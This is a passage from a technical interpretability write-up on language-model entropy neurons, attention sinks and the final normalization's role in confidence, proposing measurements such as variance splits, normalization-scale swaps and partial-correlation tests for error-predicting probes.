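No attention layer reads the output of the last MLP, so entropy neurons in that layer cannot help to maintain a sink, but they might help to erase one. In Llama 3 8B, the massive activations disappear at the last MLP. Neurons that cancel a sink lying in the ignored directions would have a low logit variance and a high share in the null space, and the context-copying study used these criteria to select entropy neurons. Gurnee and colleagues had already noticed that most of the GPT-2 neurons with the largest weights respond to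 the start of a sequence. Checking whether the selected neurons fire mainly at sink positions would distinguish erasing sinks from regulating confidence.

We could investigate why the ignored directions exist by comparing models trained from scratch without one of the two uses. In a model with Dynamic Tanh, attention sinks form but there is no shared final scale for an entropy neuron to change. If its unembedding still has singular values close to zero, the model doesn't need temperature control to develop them. We could also check a model with ordinary normalization but few sinks, such as the one with 8-dimensional heads. If the near-zero singular values disappear there, that would suggest models keep the directions for attention, although the small heads might have other effects.

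Both kinds of model already exist, but the studies that introduced them do not report the singular values of their unembeddings. The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm are a poor substitute because their ignored directions developed before the fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning was short.

The directions might also have arisen for neither purpose. Dropout made them more numerous in Pythia 160M, and the model could have started using them later. Measuring sinks, entropy neurons and small singular values at intervals during training would show which appeared first. Comparing the directions that sinks and entropy neurons use would also help. Cancedda found that other heavily attended tokens also had large dark components, but these pointed in directions almost unrelated to the first token's. Entropy neurons might likewise use their own directions. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025)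 reports that only some of the sparse-autoencoder features aligned with the near-null space have an unusually large effect on entropy, which is consistent with the space having several uses.

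## How to measure how much confidence runs through the norm

Entropy neurons show that a model can lower its confidence by lengthening the ignored part v, but not how much of the ordinary token-to-token variation in confidence arises this way. A search of research preprints found no published estimate of this share.

The closest result is in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which examined sparse-autoencoder features just before the output of Gemma 2 2B. It found a pair of features that point in opposite directions and lie partly in the last ten singular directions of the unembedding. The pair's combined activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the output. Erasing the information along these directions lowered entropy, and the effect was much smaller when the normalization scale was frozen. However, this result covers only one pair of features in one model, and an average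 change in entropy doesn't measure how much of the variation in entropy between tokens depends on the norm.

Three tests could supply the missing numbers. They need only an open model and ordinary text.

### Splitting the variance of the logit spread

Let S be the standard deviation of a token position's logits over the vocabulary, which measures how far apart they are. In an RMSNorm model without a bias, the earlier formula for the logits gives

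S = (‖u‖ / ‖x‖) · D

where u is the read part of x, and D is the spread that the logits would have if x pointed entirely along u. The fraction ‖u‖/‖x‖ is the read share. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log S = log(‖u‖ / ‖x‖) + log D

Over many tokens, the variance of log S is therefore the sum of the two terms' variances plus twice their covariance.

In an invented example, the log read share has a variance of 0.01, log D has a variance of 0.09, and their covariance is −0.01. The variance of their sum is 0.01 + 0.09 + 2(−0.01) = 0.08. The standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, so the read share typically varies by about 10% and D by about 35%.

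A study should report the variance of the read share, the variance of D and the covariance term, because any single percentage depends on how we divide the covariance. Here the read share accounts for 12.5% of the total variance (0.01/0.08), D for 112.5%, and the covariance term for −25%. If we give half of the covariance term to each side, D explains all of the variance and the read share explains none. But if every token had the same read share, the variance would be 0.09 instead of 0.08, so differences in read share make confidence more even.

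If the covariance is negative, the read share tends to be smaller at positions where the direction of u would give a sharp distribution. The ignored part, v, then lowers confidence in the predictions that would otherwise be most confident, as neuron 11.2378 does in repeated text. If the covariance is positive, v would be relatively small at those positions, and the model's confidence would vary more than D does.

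The test uses the read share instead of the norm because a nearly constant norm does not limit how much the read share can vary. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, checked eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and reports that norms concentrate in a thin shell, meaning that they vary little around a typical length. Even with the norm fixed at 100, a vector can have a read part of 60 and an ignored part of 80, or a read part of 80 and an ignored part of 60. If u points the same way in both cases, the second vector's logits are a third larger.

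The split is weak because S counts all tokens in the vocabulary equally, even though most have almost no chance of coming next and their logits hardly affect entropy. By the derivative given at the start, a small percentage rise in temperature raises entropy by that percentage times the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. For the logits 4, 2 and 0, this variance is 0.63, so a 10% rise in temperature adds about 0.06 to an entropy of 0.44. Where the model is almost certain, the variance is close to zero and the same rise hardly changes entropy. We have to change the scale to learn how it affects entropy.

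### Swapping the normalization scale

The direct way is to take the final residual vectors of a model on ordinary text and replace each one's normalization scale s with another number s′. In an RMSNorm model without a bias, the new logits are

z′ = z · s / s′

so each token gets its own temperature of s′/s. A researcher can compute this from recorded logits and scales without running the model again. (With LayerNorm, the fixed offsets from the bias must stay as they are.) The model's weights do not change, and neither does any earlier layer. This makes the test much cleaner than removing LayerNorm from GPT-2, which required fine-tuning and altered the input of every layer.

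Two useful choices for s′ are an average scale and the scale of another, randomly chosen token. The average removes the variation in scale, while the random choice keeps the variation but breaks its link with the text. If the average raises the loss, the variation was helping the model predict. If only the random scale raises it, the variation may help little, but giving tokens the wrong scale hurts prediction.

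The comparison should cover entropy, loss and calibration, because one can change while another barely does. A lower temperature always reduces entropy, but it lowers the loss on some tokens and raises it on others, so the average loss may hardly change. Average entropy can also hide a large effect if entropy rises at some tokens and falls at others. The average absolute change in entropy would reveal this.

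#### Matching the average to the position

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the first token's norm in GPT-2 Medium is often close to ten times that of other tokens. Suppose this difference persists up to the final normalization, and a text has 100 tokens, the first with a scale of 10 and the others with a scale of 1. Using the average scale, 1.09, for every token would raise the temperature of the 99 ordinary tokens by 9% and multiply the first token's logits by about nine. The result would be a large change in confidence, even though the ordinary tokens all have the same scale.

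Position can still affect the results after the first token is left out. Later tokens have more context, so they are usually easier to predict. If the scale also drifts with position, a single average would mix this drift with differences between texts. The average for position 50 should therefore come from position 50 in many other texts, and a randomly chosen scale should come from the same position.

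Even a well-matched average can make the model overconfident or underconfident overall. Fitting one temperature to the original logits and another to the swapped logits, on separate text, would remove this overall difference in confidence. The remaining difference is the effect of letting the scale vary from token to token.

#### Separating the ignored part from the read part

A swap can also produce an effect where v plays no role. Suppose two tokens have no ignored part, and their read parts point in the same direction but have lengths 100 and 200. Normalization gives both tokens the logits 4, 2 and 0, with a top probability of 87%. If we instead divide both by the average scale, the top probabilities become 75% and 93%, so the swap creates a difference in confidence that normalization had removed.

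This is a real effect of normalization, but it is not evidence of temperature control through v. To isolate v, we can leave u alone, set the length of v to its average for that position, and recompute the scale from

s′ = √(‖u‖² + ‖v̄‖²) / √d

where ‖v̄‖ is the average length. In the example, this changes nothing, because both tokens already have the average length of zero. Running both versions would show how much of the total effect comes from the ignored part.

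#### Keeping the text fixed

The measurements should also use a fixed text rather than text the model generates during the test. A change in temperature at one token can change the next word, which changes every later prediction. Mattei and Loureiro show with a toy language model that raising the temperature at every step can even lower the entropy of the whole sequence.

Raising the temperature can lower the entropy of sampled text. Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. After A, any of 1,000 words is equally likely, and after B, the next word is certain. The entropy of the two-word sequence is 6.5 nats. At a temperature of 2, the model begins with B 25% of the time, and the entropy falls to 5.7 nats. The first word is less predictable, but the model reaches the certain continuation more often. On a fixed text, the preceding words don't change with temperature,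 so each token's entropy rises with its own temperature.

### Testing for errors that the probabilities miss

The scale swap measures how the norm affects the output. A separate test, for monitors that look for mistakes, is whether the norm predicts errors better than the output probabilities do.

In principle, the length of the final residual stream vector x might contain information that no analysis of the output could recover. In an RMSNorm model whose unembedding has no exact null space, the full set of logits determines the direction of x but not its length, because scaling x up or down leaves the logits unchanged.

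The correlations between norm and entropy that Zhang and colleagues reported do not settle this. A norm that merely mirrors entropy will also correlate with loss, since the model's loss is usually higher where it is uncertain. The standard remedy is a partial correlation, which compares two quantities while holding a third fixed. With n for the norm, l for the loss, p for the top probability and r for the correlation between two of them, it is

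r(n, l given p) = (r_nl − r_np · r_lp) / √((1 − r_np²)(1 − r_lp²))

Suppose that the norm has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss and −0.6 with the top probability, and that the loss has a correlation of −0.8 with the top probability. The partial correlation is then 0.02/0.48, or about 0.04. Almost all of an apparently strong signal was already in the output. (These numbers are invented too.)

#### How much of a probe's signal is confidence

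Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this control to linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a hidden vector's entries. Carmichael trained the probes to predict whether the loss on a token was higher than the model's top probability and the norm would suggest, then measured the rank correlation between the probes' scores and the loss while holding different quantities fixed.

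| Held fixed | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Top probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Norm and top probability | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Norm, top probability and logit entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, holding the top probability and the norm fixed removed an average of 60% of the probe's correlation. Holding entropy fixed removed even more, so a test of the norm should hold both the top probability and entropy fixed.

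Holding only the norm fixed made almost no difference in GPT-2 and Qwen, but the norm may still be informative. Carmichael trained the probes to predict what the norm could not explain, and a weighted sum of a vector's entries cannot compute its length. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* similarly notes that no fixed linear map can reproduce normalization, because the scale differs from token to token. A probe meant to use the norm has to receive it as a separate input.

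Carmichael also lists a partial correlation of −0.002 between the norm and the loss in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small. This appears to be the last layer, which is the one we need, as the numbering starts at zero. But we can't use this figure to judge how well the norm predicts the loss, because the norm was one of the quantities held fixed, so its partial correlation must be about zero. The sum of squared entries, with −0.010, has the same problem because it ranks tokens in exactly the same order as the norm. The test still has to be run with the norm as the predictor and not as a control.

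#### A stricter comparison

Top probability and entropy are two summaries of the output, and another summary might predict errors better. So Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict the loss from the last layer's vector, and also controlled for its prediction. In GPT-2 Small, about half of the best probe's signal remained, with a correlation of 0.140.

For the norm, this network should receive x rescaled to length 1. Otherwise, it could use the norm, and the test would again remove what it is meant to measure. Rescaling also accounts for the possibility that the norm is partly predictable from the direction of x. For example, if u always had the same length, the read share would determine the norm exactly, and the norm would add no information.

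A surviving correlation may still have little practical value. Carmichael flagged the 10% of tokens that the GPT-2 probe rated most suspicious, did the same with a confidence monitor, and counted any token with above-median loss as an error. Of all errors, 10.8% were flagged by the probe but not the monitor. Replacing the probe with a random choice of tokens would have given 8.1%. The probes also did little better than chance at detecting confident falsehoods on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A norm that predicts token loss might also fail on TruthfulQA.

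Finally, correlated controls make it hard to say what a signal consists of. Carmichael tried to divide the GPT-2 probe's signal among the top probability, entropy, token frequency and how typical the hidden vector was. Together they explained about 67% of the signal, but entropy's share ranged from 5% to 36% depending on the order in which Carmichael added them. The total is therefore more trustworthy than the individual shares, as with the covariance in the variance split.

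### Common measurement errors

#### Recording the vector after normalization

All three tests require the vector before the final normalization, which software does not always return. A reply to the Hugging Face forum post *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* warns that "hidden_states[-1]" and "last_hidden_state" are not always interchangeable, because some models normalize the vector before returning it. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024) normalizes the states of every layer in pre-norm models except the last, which it treats as already normalized. The library's documentation should specify which vector the library returns.

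Recording the vector after the final normalization makes the norms nearly all the same. With a width of 4,096 and gains of 1, every token would have a norm of 64. Learned gains leave some variation, which can look like a weak signal. *OrthoRank* (2025), a method for speeding up models by processing only selected tokens, relies on normalized vectors having nearly uniform norms, and reports that attention sinks are the exception. A simple check is to multiply the recorded vector by the unembedding alone. If this gives the model's logits, the vector has already been through the final normalization.

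#### Including the first token

The first token of each text can by itself make large norms appear to go with high entropy. It has no context, so the prediction after it is usually uncertain, and in some models its norm is also very large. These tokens form a separate cluster in a scatter plot, and the correlation drops when we remove them. In GPT-2, we also need to remove the tokens that mark the end of a text, because they too have unusually large scales.

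#### Mixing positions or token frequencies

A gradual drift with position is harder to see. It produces a correlation in the pooled data that weakens or disappears among tokens at the same position.

Token frequency can also mislead. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's frequency and the variance of its input embedding, so rare tokens tend to start with longer vectors. Nobody seems to have checked how much of this difference remains at the last layer. If some does, the norm partly depends on the current input token, and some tokens are harder to continue than others. This effect would make the correlation between norm and confidence shrink when only occurrences of the same token are compared.

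#### Choosing the cut-off for the ignored part

The variance split also depends on where the ignored part begins. For a width of 4,096, Stolfo and colleagues' cut-off gives 40 ignored directions, and Xu's gives about 205. Guda divides the stream differently, separating the predicted token's direction and a few directions that vary most between prompts from everything else. The unembedding can still turn much of that remainder into logits for other tokens, so it is not an ignored part as defined here.

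If the cut-off is too low, u includes directions that the unembedding barely reads. A token with a large component in those directions has a higher read share but a lower D, because much of the length of u contributes little to the logits. This alone can create a negative covariance, which would look like a mechanism that dampens confident predictions. If the cut-off is so low that no directions are left for v, the read share is always 1 and D accounts for all the variance. If the cut-off is too high, v affects the logits directly, and the formula for S no longer holds.

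A study should therefore repeat the split at a range of cut-offs and report how much the logits change at each one when v is removed with the scale frozen. If the three variance terms stay about the same over a range where this change is negligible, the choice of cut-off matters little. If they shift steadily, there is no clear boundary between the read and ignored parts, and a single figure for the norm's share would mostly reflect the chosen cut-off.
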